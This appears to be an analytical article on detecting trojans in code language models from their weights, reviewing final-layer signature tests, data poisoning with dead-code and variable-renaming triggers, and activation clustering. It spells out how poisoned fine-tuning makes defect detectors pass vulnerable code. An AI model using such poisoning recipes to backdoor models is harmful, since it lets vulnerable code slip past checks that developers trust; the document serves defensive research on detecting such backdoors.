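# Weight-Based Trojan Signatures in Language Models of Code

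## Trojans in code models and the idea of checking weights alone

A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Language models of code are neural networks trained on source code for tasks such as finding security flaws or completing a half-written line, and they can carry trojans like any other model. For example, a trojaned model that checks for security flaws might classify a dangerous function as safe whenever the function contains a harmless line that the attacker chose.

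Training adjusts a model's weights, the millions of numbers that determine its output, so a trojan that came from training must be somewhere in those numbers. In *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021) reported that an inspector can often find a trojan in an image classifier's weights without running the model, because the last-layer weights for the attacker's chosen answer tend to be higher than the rest. This pattern is called a trojan signature. Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024) looked for the same pattern in trojaned code models, in *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, and did not see it. Their negative result could mean that these trojans leave no readable trace in the weights, or only that they leave none in the place and form that the test examined.

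### How a classifier reaches its answer

The models in both studies are classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. Nearly all of a classifier's network turns the input into a list of numbers called the feature vector. CodeBERT, a widely used code model with about 125 million weights, represents a piece of code internally as 768 numbers. *CodeXGLUE* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), a collection of benchmark tasks for code models, turns CodeBERT into a classifier by adding two small layers on top.

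The second of those layers is the final layer, a table of weights with one row for each class. The classifier multiplies every number in the feature vector by the matching weight in a row and adds up the products, which gives that class its score. If *z* is the feature vector and *W*ᵢ is the row for class *i*, then

score of class *i* = *W*ᵢ · *z*

Many models add a constant to each class's score. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities without changing their order, so the model predicts the class with the highest score.

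An invented example with two features shows the arithmetic. Let the row for "safe" be (0.5, −1) and the row for "vulnerable" be (−0.5, 1). A function with the feature vector (1, 2) scores 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 for "safe" and −0.5 + 2 = 1.5 for "vulnerable", so the classifier flags it. If adding a trigger changes the feature vector to (5, 2), the scores become 0.5 and −0.5, and the same function passes as safe. Here the trojan works through the earlier layers, which produce a different feature vector, while the final layer stays the same. A trojan could also work through the final layer's rows, or through both. An inspector who looks only at the final layer therefore assumes that at least part of the effect ends up there.

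CodeBERT's final layer has only 1,536 weights (768 features for each of two classes), roughly one in 80,000 of the model's total.

Developers rarely train a code model from scratch. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) describe the usual process in their survey, *Security of Language Models for Code*. The model is first pretrained on a large general body of code, for instance by hiding parts of a program and training the model to fill them in. It is then fine-tuned, or trained further, on a smaller set of examples for one specific task. Full fine-tuning may change every weight, while frozen fine-tuning keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains only the classifier on top. The difference matters to an inspector because frozen fine-tuning can introduce a trojan only in the classifier.

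### Two tasks, two triggers

The Houston researchers used two standard tasks from CodeXGLUE. In defect detection, the model receives a C function and decides whether it contains a vulnerability that an attacker could exploit, such as a resource leak. The examples come from Devign, a dataset of 27,318 hand-labelled functions from two large open-source projects, the emulator QEMU and the video software FFmpeg. In clone detection, the model receives two pieces of Java code and decides whether they do the same thing, which is useful for spotting plagiarism or duplicated code. Those pairs come from the BigCloneBench dataset.

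Both tasks are still in use. *One Model, Many Skills* (2026) evaluates fine-tuned models on the same two datasets, but omits code generation on the grounds that recent large models tend to beat fine-tuned ones there. So the question here concerns fairly small, specialised classifiers, and an answer for them may not apply to the large coding assistants that many programmers now use.

An attacker can install a trojan by editing the weights directly, but the more common method is data poisoning. The attacker adds a trigger to some of the fine-tuning examples and changes their labels to the answer the trigger is meant to produce, called the target class. In *TrojanedCM*, Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2023) used this method to build a public collection of clean and trojaned code models, which the 2024 search for signatures drew on. For defect detection, they added a trigger to functions labelled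 "defective" and relabelled them "non-defective".

They used two kinds of trigger. Dead-code insertion adds a line that does nothing, such as a declaration of an unused variable or an assertion that is always true. Variable renaming changes an existing variable's name to one from the attacker's list.

One of their examples is a short QEMU function, `mips_cpu_realizefn`, which initialises an emulated MIPS processor. The dataset labels it defective, and the researchers suggest this may be because it passes variables to other functions without checking for buffer overflows. In the first poisoned version, they add the line `assert(-15<=0);` just before the call that resets the processor. The assertion is always true, so the function behaves as before. In the second, they rename the variable `cpu` to `panel_id`, so that `cpu_reset(CPU(cpu))` becomes `cpu_reset(CPU(panel_id))`, which also leaves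 the function's behaviour unchanged. They label both versions non-defective, although the suspected flaw remains.

A model learns the trojan because fine-tuning adjusts its weights to make each example's label more probable. The poisoned examples all contain the trigger and are labeled "safe", though their code otherwise resembles vulnerable code. Associating the trigger with "safe" therefore reduces the error on all of them at once, while barely increasing it on the clean examples. This takes few poisoned examples. The researchers poisoned 2–5% of the training data, which for defect detection would be roughly 440 to 1,090 of 21,854 functions.

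They also tried planting triggers in both defective and non-defective functions and reversing each one's label. This attack succeeded far less often, and they dropped the idea. Presumably it is easier for a model to learn to give one fixed answer when a trigger is present than to reverse the answer it would otherwise have given.

A related study, *Occlusion-based Detection of Trojan-triggering Inputs in Large Language Models of Code* (Hussain, Rabin and colleagues, 2023), shows how a trigger changes a trojaned CodeBERT's output. The model classified another QEMU function as vulnerable, as the dataset does. After the researchers added `int capacity = 5333;` directly after a `return` statement, where the program can never reach it, the model classified the function as safe.

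The trojan works the same way in clone detection, with the dead line in one of the two snippets. In the 2023 papers, the trigger changes the model's prediction from "clones" to "non-clones", so that copied code would pass as original. The 2024 paper reverses the labels, with class 0 meaning clones. This does not affect a search for signatures, because the target class is class 0 in both descriptions.

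### Why accuracy tests miss a trojan

An ordinary test measures how often a model labels held-out examples correctly. Those examples contain the attacker's trigger only by accident, so they rarely activate the trojan. To measure the trojan's effect, researchers use the attack success rate, which Hussain, Rabin and colleagues (2024) define in *Trojans in Large Language Models of Code* as the proportion of inputs containing the trigger on which the model gives the attacker's answer. The two measures can differ widely, as they do for CodeBERT in the TrojanedCM collection.

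| CodeBERT model | Accuracy on ordinary test data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Defect detection, clean | 63.32% | – |
| Defect detection, variable renaming | 60.36% | 99.10% |
| Defect detection, dead code | 60.51% | 86.75% |
| Clone detection, clean | 97.50% | – |
| Clone detection, dead code | 97.14% | 100.00% |

The trojaned defect detectors are about three points less accurate than the clean one, a difference of some 80 functions in a test set of 2,732. An auditor would need the clean model to measure this drop, and even then it is an unreliable sign of a trojan. Lu and colleagues got 62.08% when they fine-tuned CodeBERT on the same task without poisoning. CodeT5-small, a smaller model, scored slightly higher with a dead-code trojan (63.91%) than without one (62.99%).

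The attack success rate, as defined above, can also include vulnerable functions that the model would have passed as safe without the trigger. A clean defect detector with 63% accuracy passes some vulnerable functions, so its attack success rate would not be zero. A rate of 99% leaves little doubt that the trigger works, but the 43% that the collection reports for one of the larger models with dead-code triggers is hard to interpret without knowing how many of those functions the model would have passed anyway. The occlusion study avoided this problem by keeping only cases in which the model called a function vulnerable without the trigger and safe with it.

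Computing an attack success rate requires knowing the trigger. The attacker knows it, as does a researcher who planted it, but the defender, who most needs the rate, does not.

### The auditor's position

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes how an attacker could download a model from a public repository, fine-tune a trojan into it, and upload the result under a similar name. If a company then downloaded the altered model to use as a defect detector, the attacker could submit vulnerable code containing the trigger, perhaps as a contribution to an open-source project, and the detector would approve it.

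So far, researchers have demonstrated this threat but have not caught anyone carrying it out. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are not currently turning up in the wild, and that applying the programme's detectors to models from public repositories revealed no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. How reassuring that is depends on how good the detectors are.

Fields and colleagues describe the recipient of such a model as having its weights but no access to the training data, no information about the trigger, and no knowledge of whether the model contains a trojan. In the TrojanedCM paper, Hussain and colleagues argue that this is the normal situation for language models, because most developers release them without their training sets and because it is difficult to design a revealing test without knowing what kind of poisoning to look for. Public benchmarks such as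 Devign are of limited help, because the version an auditor can download is clean.

Auditors with more access or resources can use other checks. If they have the training data, they can use statistical methods to search it for poisoned examples. Another approach, trigger inversion, searches for a change to the input that pushes the model towards a particular class. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in their programme's competitions, though it requires a lot of computing. It is also harder to apply to code than to images. An image can change by tiny amounts, which lets an algorithm follow the gradient towards a trigger, but a program consists of discrete tokens, with no halfway point between `cpu` and `panel_id`.

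A third kind of check screens inputs as they arrive. OSeqL, an occlusion method from Hussain and colleagues, deletes one line of a program at a time, runs the model on each shortened version, and looks for a line whose removal flips the model's prediction and changes its confidence by an unusually large amount. In one setting with a trojaned CodeBERT, it reported a trigger in 441 of 442 triggered functions. It also reported one in 266 of 448 clean functions, which fell to 122 after the researchers excluded lines containing only a curly brace. Each function took about three and a half seconds. Besides raising false alarms, the method can detect a trigger only when a triggered input arrives, by which time the model is already in use.

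All checks on behaviour have another problem, which Reese and colleagues met throughout their programme. If a model keeps misclassifying some kind of input, the cause may be a trojan or just bad training. A defect detector that gets more than a third of its ordinary test cases wrong makes many errors that an auditor might suspect come from a trojan.

A weight-only audit would avoid much of this. It needs no data and no guess about the trigger, and the auditor can finish it before the model handles any real input. If the final layer is enough, the audit only requires averaging two rows of 768 numbers, which takes a laptop a fraction of a second. A company could check every model it downloads this way.

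The drawback is that the auditor never observes the model doing anything wrong. The evidence has to come entirely from a difference between trojaned and clean weights, and someone has to show that poisoning reliably produces one. The invented example above shows that it may not do so in the final layer, since a trigger can succeed by altering only the feature vector. Fields and colleagues still had reason to expect the target class to stand out, because of how training updates each row.

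## The argument for a signature and the evidence from image models

Gradient descent, the usual way of training a classifier, changes the weights in small steps, using a few examples at a time. For the final layer the change follows a short formula, on which Fields and colleagues build their argument. Take an example with feature vector *z*. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that the model gives to class *i*, and let *y*ᵢ be 1 if the example's label is class *i* and 0 if it is not. One training step then changes row *i* as follows:

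*W*ᵢ → *W*ᵢ + η(*y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)*z*

Here η is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the step size. The formula holds for any softmax classifier trained on cross-entropy loss. This loss, the standard measure of error, is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label.

Every probability lies between 0 and 1, so *y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ is positive for the row of the labelled class and negative for all the others. In a traffic-sign classifier, training on a picture of a stop sign adds a multiple of its features to the "stop" row and subtracts multiples of the same features from the other rows. After training, each row equals its starting values, plus features from its own class, minus features from every other class.

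Suppose an attacker puts a yellow sticker on signs of every kind and labels them all "speed limit". Fields and colleagues write the features of a stickered sign as *z* + Δ, where *z* represents the original sign's features and Δ is the change the trigger causes. They expect most of the original features to survive because the sticker hides only a small part of the sign. Since the label is the target class *t*, the step adds η(1 − *p*ₜ)(*z* + Δ) to the target row. Training adds features of stop signs, yield signs and other signs to the "speed limit" row, whereas every other row gains features only from its own class.

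The last step of the argument is that features in most image classifiers are never negative, because they come out of a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding a positive multiple of such a feature vector to the target row cannot lower any of the row's weights. The poisoned examples therefore raise the target row's average and lower the other rows' averages.

This argument gives the direction of the effect but not its size. Clean stop signs still subtract from the "speed limit" row, and they usually outnumber the stickered ones. Once the model has learned the trigger, *p*ₜ is close to 1 for poisoned examples, so they barely change the row. Only measurements on real models can show whether the target row ends up high enough to notice.

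### Measuring how far one row stands out

Fields and colleagues average the weights in each row and apply Dixon's Q test, a statistical test for a single outlier in a small set of numbers:

Q = (largest average − second-largest average) ÷ (largest average − smallest average)

Suppose a classifier has eight classes with row averages, in thousandths, of −6, −4, −3, −1, 0, 2, 4 and 14. The gap between the two highest averages is 10 and the full range is 20, so Q is 0.50. For eight values, Fields and colleagues give a threshold of 0.468 for 90% confidence. LibreTexts' *Appendix 06*, a reference table for chemists, gives the same figure, and 0.526 for 95%. An inspector working at 90% confidence would flag this model and name the class with the average of 14 as the likely target, but one working at 95% would not flag it.

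The result also depends on rows unrelated to the trojan. If the lowest average were −26 instead of −6, Q would fall to 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25, and the model would pass at either level even though the target row had not changed.

The thresholds in such tables assume independent values from a normal distribution. Row averages are not quite independent, since each training step that raises one row lowers the others. For their largest experiment, Fields and colleagues reported error rates at a range of thresholds instead of relying on the table.

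### Results on image classifiers

That experiment used 174 trojaned and 502 clean image classifiers from the TrojAI programme, including ResNet, DenseNet and VGG models. The poisoned share of the training data ranged from 2% to 50%. Some triggers were small coloured polygons, and others were Instagram filters that altered the whole picture. In two of the three trojaned models that Fields and colleagues plot, many of the target row's weights moved from negative values to small positive ones. In the third, the whole row shifted slightly upwards.

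With a threshold of 0.38, the test missed 2% of the models with polygon triggers and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones, about 19 of the 502. Filter triggers were harder to detect, as the error rates at other thresholds show.

| Trigger | Q threshold | Clean models flagged | Trojaned models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygon | 0.297 | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| Polygon | 0.433 | 1.8% | 4.5% |
| Polygon | 0.492 | 1.0% | 8.0% |
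| Filter | 0.121 | 44.6% | 4.7% |
| Filter | 0.199 | 24.3% | 9.3% |
| Filter | 0.293 | 9.0% | 16.3% |
| Filter | 0.370 | 4.0% | 19.7% |

The preprint's text contradicts these figures for filters. It reports 2% missed and 9% false alarms at a threshold of 0.3, but the table shows 16.3% missed at almost the same threshold. The text and the table cannot both be right, because raising the threshold can only increase the number of missed models, and the table already shows 4.7% missed at 0.121. The poster that Fields and colleagues presented at a 2021 computer-vision workshop supports the table, with 85% accuracy at 9% false alarms. The paper's introduction also claims that 98% of the trojaned TrojAI models were detected with under 4% false alarms, which is true only of the polygon triggers.

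Fields and colleagues chose the thresholds in the table using the same models they scored, so error rates on new models could be somewhat higher.

More poisoning tended to produce a higher Q, with a correlation of 0.27 for polygons and 0.51 for filters. Fields and colleagues conclude that an attacker has to choose between a reliable trigger and a well-hidden one. However, the squared correlations show that the poisoning rate accounts for only about 7% of the variation in Q for polygons and 26% for filters.

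The poisoning rate matters because the Houston researchers used 2–5%, which is at the bottom of the TrojAI range. A later retest on image models suggests that low rates weaken the signature without removing it. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) applied the row-average method to ResNets of three sizes. The method detected 32 of 48 trojaned models at 1% poisoning, 40 of 48 at 5%, and 43 of 48 at 10%, and it wrongly flagged 9 of 60 clean models.

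Fields and colleagues also trained their own traffic-sign classifiers, all with the same architecture and 43 classes, to rule out class size as the explanation for the signature. Poisoning adds examples to the target class, and a large class might raise its own row without any trojan. The dataset already had 210 examples of one sign and 2,250 of another, yet Q completely separated the trojaned models from the clean ones at poisoning rates from 10% to 50%.

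A third set of models came from the creators of TrojanNN, an attack on models that someone else has already trained. The attacker picks internal neurons that strongly influence the output, designs a trigger that activates them, and retrains only the later layers. The target row clearly stood out in the face-recognition and speech-recognition models. In the speech models, the target row's average rose almost twice as much when the attack used neurons in a late, fully connected layer as when it used an earlier convolutional layer. Fields and colleagues attribute this to the frozen layers, which force the trojan into the part of the network that the test examines. By the same reasoning, a signature in a code model should be easier to see after fine-tuning with frozen layers, and Hussain and colleagues included this setting to make any signature more explicit.

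The test failed on a TrojanNN model that estimates age. The target row's average was higher than in a clean version of the model, and the other rows' averages were lower, as the theory predicts. But the target row's average was unusually low in the clean version, and the increase did not make it the highest. An auditor with only the trojaned model could not have seen that it had increased.

An attacker who knows about the test can also hide the signature, at some cost to the model's accuracy or the trigger's reliability.

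### What happens when features can be negative

The derivation assumes cross-entropy loss, a trigger that works on inputs from any class, and original features that the trigger leaves mostly intact. It also assumes non-negative features. Reese and colleagues repeat this last condition and add that most common architectures meet it because their final features come from a ReLU.

The update formula shows why the condition matters. Averaging it over all the weights in a row gives

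change in row average = η(*y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) × (mean of the features in *z*)

ReLU features have a positive mean, so a poisoned example always raises the average weight in the target row. If features can take either sign, their mean may be close to zero, and the average weight then hardly changes, however much the individual weights do.

If a poisoned example has the four features (3, 1, 0, 2) and the step size η(1 − *p*ₜ) is 0.1, the target row changes by (0.3, 0.1, 0, 0.2) and its average rises by 0.15. If the features are instead (3, −3, 1, −1), the row changes by (0.3, −0.3, 0.1, −0.1) and its average stays the same. The target class's score for the example rises by 1.4 in the first case and 2.0 in the second, so the row average did not change in the case where the model learned more about the trigger. If the mean of the features were negative, the row's average would fall.

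These follow from plain gradient descent. Optimisers such as Adam rescale each weight's step, which makes the proportion inexact, but positive and negative features still push their weights in opposite directions.

The retest by Yu and colleagues partly supports this reasoning. Across 1,350 trojaned and 232 clean image classifiers, the row-average method detected 57.78% of the trojaned models and flagged 15.51% of the clean ones, even with thresholds tuned separately for each dataset and architecture. A smaller comparison with eight patch triggers shows how much the results depend on the architecture. Each cell below gives the share of trojaned models detected, then the share of clean models flagged.

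| Architecture | Final features | CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogleNet | Non-negative | 100% / 10% | 100% / 0% |
| ResNet18 | Non-negative | 97% / 0% | 100% / 10% |
| VGG16 | Non-negative | 3% / 0% | 45% / 10% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | Either sign | 59% / 10% | 78% / 5% |
| PreactResNet18 | Either sign | 0% / 10% | 0% / 10% |

GoogleNet, ResNet18 and PreactResNet18 behave as the formula predicts. VGG16 does not, because the method missed most of its trojans even though its features are non-negative. EfficientNet-B3 is an exception in the other direction. The sign of the features evidently affects detection, but it cannot fully explain the results.

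Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), an overlapping group, examined individual models for other changes in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*. They point to the bias, the constant that many classifiers add to each class's score. A poisoned example raises the target class's bias by η(1 − *p*ₜ), whatever the example's features are, and the row-average test ignores the bias. In a ResNet18 with a trigger blended into the picture, the target class had an unremarkable row average but the largest bias. In two PreactResNet18 models, the target row had an unusually long tail of negative weights, which pulled its average down. Their detector combines several measurements of the final layer's weights and biases. On a benchmark of more than 5,000 models, it found 97.17% of trojaned models with 0.95% false alarms. In image models, then, the final layer often contains evidence of a trojan that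 the row average does not capture.

Yu, Yin and colleagues propose head random probing in place of row averages. The method feeds random feature vectors directly into the classifier's last block and checks whether one class receives an abnormally large share of the probability. In the 1,350-model comparison, it detected 98.96% of the trojaned models, with 1.72% false alarms. The researchers first calibrated it on 85 clean and 485 trojaned models, so unlike the original Q test, it needs reference models.

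The method is closely related to row averages. For architectures with non-negative features, the random numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the last block is a single layer with *d* features, the expected score of a class is *d*/2 times its row average, plus its bias. For most architectures whose features take either sign, the random numbers centre on zero, so the weights contribute nothing to the expected score. The rows differ instead in the spread of their scores, which is proportional to the row's length (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). Using zero-centred random numbers on PreactResNet18 raised detection from 57.1% to 98.1%.

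Row length is also a problematic signature. In the probing study, Yu and colleagues list a longer target row among the changes that a trojan may cause. In *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse*, Gu, Javidi and colleagues (2024), including Fields, found the opposite in ResNet18 classifiers, where the target row was consistently shorter than the others. They measured variation in row length as the standard deviation divided by the mean. On the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, poisoning 5% of the data raised this figure from 0.009 to 0.053. A clean traffic-sign model already scored 0.180, so no single cut-off would work for both datasets.

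### What happens with two classes

Defect detection and clone detection each have only two classes, which changes the problem more than the choice of features does. The following points are deductions from the equations, not experimental results.

Dixon's Q can't distinguish a trojaned model from a clean one when there are only two row averages. The second-largest average is also the smallest, so the gap between the top two equals the range, and Q is 1 whenever they differ. Averages of −0.002 and 0.002 give the same Q as averages of −0.2 and 0.2. The LibreTexts table of critical values starts at three data points, where the 90% threshold is 0.941.

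Replacing Q with another comparison between the rows does not help much, because the rows do not change independently. With two classes, *p*₁ + *p*₂ = 1 and *y*₁ + *y*₂ = 1, so *y*₂ − *p*₂ = −(*y*₁ − *p*₁). Whatever a training step adds to one row, it subtracts from the other. With eight classes, the other seven rows share the decrease that balances the target row's increase, so the target row stands out. With two, the rows are negatives of each other apart from their random starting values. They therefore have roughly the same length, and their averages are the same distance from the midpoint, on opposite sides.

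One row will therefore almost always have the higher average, and an auditor who does not know the target class cannot tell whether a trojan raised it. Ordinary differences between the classes, such as one having more examples, could produce the same pattern. The size of the gap might still reveal a trojan if trojaned models reliably had larger gaps than clean ones. To find out, an auditor would need to compare the model with clean models of the same architecture, fine-tuned on the same task.

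## The test on code models

The TrojanedCM collection from Hussain and colleagues allows such a comparison. It contains clean and trojaned versions of nine pretrained code models: CodeBERT, PLBART, three sizes of CodeT5, and four versions of its successor, CodeT5+. CodeT5-small has 60 million weights, and the largest models have 770 million. Seven of the nine belong to the CodeT5 family, so they are less varied than nine unrelated models would be.

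For defect detection, the researchers fine-tuned each model once on clean data, once on data with renamed variables, and once on data with dead code. For clone detection, they used only clean data and data with dead code. They trained on 100,000 pairs of snippets and always put the line of dead code in the first quarter of the second snippet to make the attack more successful.

This gives 27 trojaned models, all fully fine-tuned. For the signature search, Hussain and colleagues added eight frozen models by training CodeBERT, PLBART, CodeT5-base and CodeT5+ 220M with each of the two triggers. The abstract mentions only nine trojaned models, apparently counting the pretrained models, but the appendix covers all 35.

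### Looking for a shift

For each model, the researchers drew the two rows of the final layer as two smooth curves. If the model had the signature that Fields and colleagues described, the target class's curve would lie to the right of the other. The smoothing method, Gaussian kernel density estimation, uses this formula:

f(x) = (1/*nh*) Σ K((x − xᵢ)/*h*)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the *n* weights in one row, K is the standard bell curve, and *h* is the bandwidth. The formula centers a bell on each weight, with its width set by *h*, and averages the bells, so the curve is high where many weights have similar values. A larger *h* gives a smoother curve. Because each bell is symmetrical, smoothing does not change the curve's mean, so the curve for a row with a higher average is still further to the right.

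The researchers saw no such shift in any of the 35 models, although most of the trojans worked well.

| Fine-tuning | Task and trigger | Trojaned models | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Defect detection, renaming | 9 | 60–63% | 93–99% |
| Full | Defect detection, dead code | 9 | 60–64% | 43–87% |
| Full | Clone detection, dead code | 9 | 97–98% | 97–100% |
| Frozen | Defect detection, renaming | 4 | 55–57% | 61–74% |
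| Frozen | Defect detection, dead code | 4 | 55–57% | 10–25% |

The evidence of a trojan is clearest in the clone detectors. Clean clone detectors were about 97% accurate, so ordinary mistakes could not produce attack success rates this high.

### How real the frozen trojans are

The frozen models had barely learned the task, though they are supposed to be the most revealing because training could change only the classifier. About 54% of Devign's functions are labeled "safe", so a program that always answered "safe" would score about 54%. The frozen models, including the clean ones, scored between 54% and 57%. On a test set of 2,732 functions, chance alone can move a score by about a percentage point, so only CodeT5-base, at 57%, clearly did better than always answering "safe".

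Such weak classifiers make the attack success rate hard to interpret. A model that labeled every function "safe" would do the same for every vulnerable function containing a trigger, so its success rate would be 100% even without a trojan. The 61–74% for variable renaming could therefore include many functions that the model would have labeled safe anyway.

The dead-code results make that less likely, but they raise another problem. With dead code, the attack success rate on frozen CodeBERT was 9.6%. If this counts every vulnerable function with a trigger, the model still flagged more than 90% of them. For its accuracy to be 55.6%, it would also have had to flag about three-quarters of the safe functions, assuming that the dead line did not itself make code look more dangerous. That would be strange for a classifier trained mostly on functions labelled "safe". Perhaps the researchers counted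 only functions that the model had flagged before they added the trigger. In that case, variable renaming reversed most of the model's correct warnings, but renaming a variable to anything might often do that to such an unsure classifier.

Hussain and colleagues do not report running the same triggered functions through the clean frozen models, which would show how much of the effect comes from poisoning. The large gap between the two triggers suggests that at least some of the renaming effect comes from a real trojan. The four dead-code models provide little evidence about signatures either way because, as the researchers acknowledge, poisoning installed those trojans only very weakly.

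### Model size and stealthy triggers

Hussain and colleagues offer two explanations for the missing shift. One is that code models are much larger than the image models Fields and colleagues examined, so the trojan is spread over more weights and changes each one less.

This explanation fits poorly with the paper's own results. CodeT5-small has 60 million weights and showed no shift, while the image models included VGG networks, which typically have more than 120 million. The final layer also grows much less than the rest of the model, from about 1,000 weights in CodeT5-small to about 2,000 in CodeT5-large. Above all, size cannot explain the results for the frozen models, because their pretrained weights stayed fixed and the trojan could not spread through them.

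The other explanation is that code triggers are stealthier than image triggers such as filters, and that a model needs only tiny weight changes to learn them. On this view, these changes matter only when a triggered input produces activations that amplify them. The image-model results do not support a simple version of this idea, because small polygons left a clearer signature than filters that altered the whole picture. Code may be different, though, because a pretrained code model already represents `cpu` and `panel_id` as different tokens and may not need to change much to treat one of them as a sign of safety. The experiment cannot confirm this because it has no conspicuous code trigger for comparison.

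The low poisoning rate of 2–5% could have the same effect. In *Backdoors in Code Summarizers*, 20 poisoned samples out of 454,451 were enough for a code model to learn a trojan. Once a model has learned the trigger, further poisoned examples hardly change the final layer, so a trojan that is easy to learn may shift that layer only slightly. However, Yu and colleagues still detected two-thirds of their trojaned ResNets at 1% poisoning, so the rate alone is unlikely to explain the 35 negative results. Training the same code models at poisoning rates of 10%, 25% and 50% would test this directly.

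### What the classifier code shows

The structure of the classifiers suggests a simpler explanation. The argument for a shift assumes that features are never negative, and it is much weaker if they can be positive or negative and average close to zero.

According to the TrojanedCM documentation, Hussain and colleagues used Salesforce's published fine-tuning code for CodeT5. PyABSA, an open-source library for text analysis, contains an adapted copy of the defect classifier from that code. In this copy, a single layer converts the model's last hidden state into class scores, with no ReLU in between to remove negative values. In CodeBERT and PLBART, the hidden state comes from a normalisation step that centres the features on zero before applying a learned scale and offset, so their mean is probably small. CodeT5's normalisation does not centre the features, but they can still be positive or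 negative.

The clone detectors are built differently. *run clone*, a public copy of the CodeT5 training script for clone detection, loads a separate model class for this task. PyABSA's code also includes a classifier that takes an input of twice the usual length, evidently for pairs of snippets. This classifier passes the combined features through a hidden layer and then through tanh, which maps every number to between −1 and 1, so the final layer again receives features that can be positive or negative. For a model with 768 features per snippet, the hidden layer has about 1.18 million weights and the final layer only 1,536. The trojan could therefore easily be in the hidden layer, which the researchers did not plot.

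It is less clear which classifier CodeBERT had. *Measuring Impacts of Poisoning on Model Parameters and Embeddings* (Hussain, Rabin and Alipour, 2024), a follow-up study of what appears to be the same model, reports using Microsoft's code for CodeBERT and Salesforce's for CodeT5. CodeBERT has the same architecture as the language model RoBERTa. RoBERTa's standard classifier, quoted in the Hugging Face forum question *What is the purpose of the additional dense layer in classification heads?*, also has a hidden layer followed by tanh. If CodeBERT had this classifier, even the frozen CodeBERT could have learned its trojan outside the final layer.

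So the final features can be negative in every version of the code, and the update formula gives little reason to expect a shift whether or not the model has a trojan. If the frozen CodeT5 models had the single-layer classifier, any trojan they learned must be in the final layer, because training changed nothing else. To work, the trojan needs weights that match the pattern of features the trigger produces, with the same signs, and such weights can average zero.

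This explanation is deduced from the code, and the results for VGG16 and EfficientNet-B3 show that the sign of the features does not fully explain when a shift appears. A researcher could easily test the explanation by measuring the mean of the features on triggered functions, or by putting a ReLU before the final layer, retraining, and checking for a shift.

### How much the plots could reveal

The researchers compared the curves by eye and reported no measure of the distance between them, so they could have missed a small shift. Suppose each row has 768 weights that are still close to their starting values, which the software library PyTorch by default draws at random from between −0.036 and 0.036. The weights in a row then have a standard deviation of about 0.021, while the averages of two such rows typically differ by only about 0.001. A simple statistical test would detect a gap of 0.005,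 which is nearly five times that typical difference. On a plot, however, the two curves would be only a quarter of a standard deviation apart and would almost completely overlap.

A numerical test would still not be enough to identify a trojan, because with only two classes the gap between the rows means little without clean models for comparison. TrojanedCM originally included 18 clean classifiers for these two tasks, and Hussain and colleagues list their accuracies but do not show their weight curves. Clean curves could also have revealed other differences, such as wider rows or longer tails. Making the comparison now would take more work, because the fine-tuned models are no longer available for download. According to the repository's documentation, which offers scripts for retraining them, the university server hosting the models ran into storage constraints.

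The search also left out models that write code, although TrojanedCM included 18 trojaned ones. These generate Java from a written request, and the trigger word "exit" makes them insert `System.exit(0);`, which ends the program. The attack succeeded in 75–100% of cases. The final layer of such a model has one row for each token in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands, so these models don't have the problem of having only two rows. But the output the attacker wants is a sequence of several common tokens, and it is not obvious that any one of their rows would stand out.

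Hussain and colleagues, who presented the work at a machine-learning workshop in May 2024, conclude that detecting trojans in code models from weights alone is hard. Their experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that a visible shift in the final layer is not a usable sign of a trojan in these classifiers. They did not test other patterns in that layer or any pattern in earlier layers.

### Attention weights and activations

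The group looked at earlier layers in two follow-up studies, this time comparing trojaned models with clean ones. The first, *Measuring Impacts of Poisoning on Model Parameters and Neuron Activations* (Hussain, Rabin and colleagues, 2024), examined a CodeBERT defect detector with a variable-renaming trojan and an attack success rate of 99.22%. It focused on the attention weights, which control how much the model draws on each token when it processes the others. CodeBERT has about 21 million of these weights in its 12 layers, and their distributions were almost identical in the clean and trojaned models. The study found the same in CodeT5.

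They also subtracted each weight's pretrained value from its fine-tuned value, which can reveal small changes that a plot of the weights would hide. In CodeBERT's last layer, the trojaned model had moved slightly further from the pretrained weights than the clean model had, but in CodeT5 it had moved less. These differences point in opposite directions, so an auditor could not build a rule on them. They may also be ordinary variation between training runs, since there was only one clean and one trojaned model for each architecture.

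In another experiment, Hussain and colleagues tested whether undoing part of CodeBERT's fine-tuning could reveal a trojan. They looked for a large drop in attack success without a matching drop in accuracy. They reset an attention weight to its pretrained value if the ratio of its new value to its old one exceeded a threshold. With a threshold of 1.1, which resets weights that grew by more than 10%, the attack still succeeded 98.52% of the time. With a threshold of 1.001, it succeeded 82.78% of the time, and accuracy fell from 62.30% to 60.07%. Because both figures fell, the researchers saw no sign of a trojan. The trojan evidently does not depend on a few attention weights that grew a lot. But the method would not reset weights that shrank, so much of the fine-tuning may have remained in place.

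The clearest differences appeared when the researchers ran the models on triggered functions. They recorded CodeBERT's activations, the numbers that each layer produces for a given input, and sorted them into 50 groups by similarity. In the first six layers of the trojaned model, triggered functions were scattered across all the groups. In the last six, a large share fell into a single group. The clean model showed no such concentration.

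The embeddings, the 768 numbers the model uses to represent a whole function, showed a similar pattern. When the researchers plotted them in two dimensions, the trojaned CodeBERT's triggered functions formed about five clusters, matching the five types of trigger in the data. In the clean model, the triggered functions were mixed in with the ordinary ones. Hussain and colleagues repeated the analysis with six types of trigger and found around six clusters in both CodeBERT and CodeT5.

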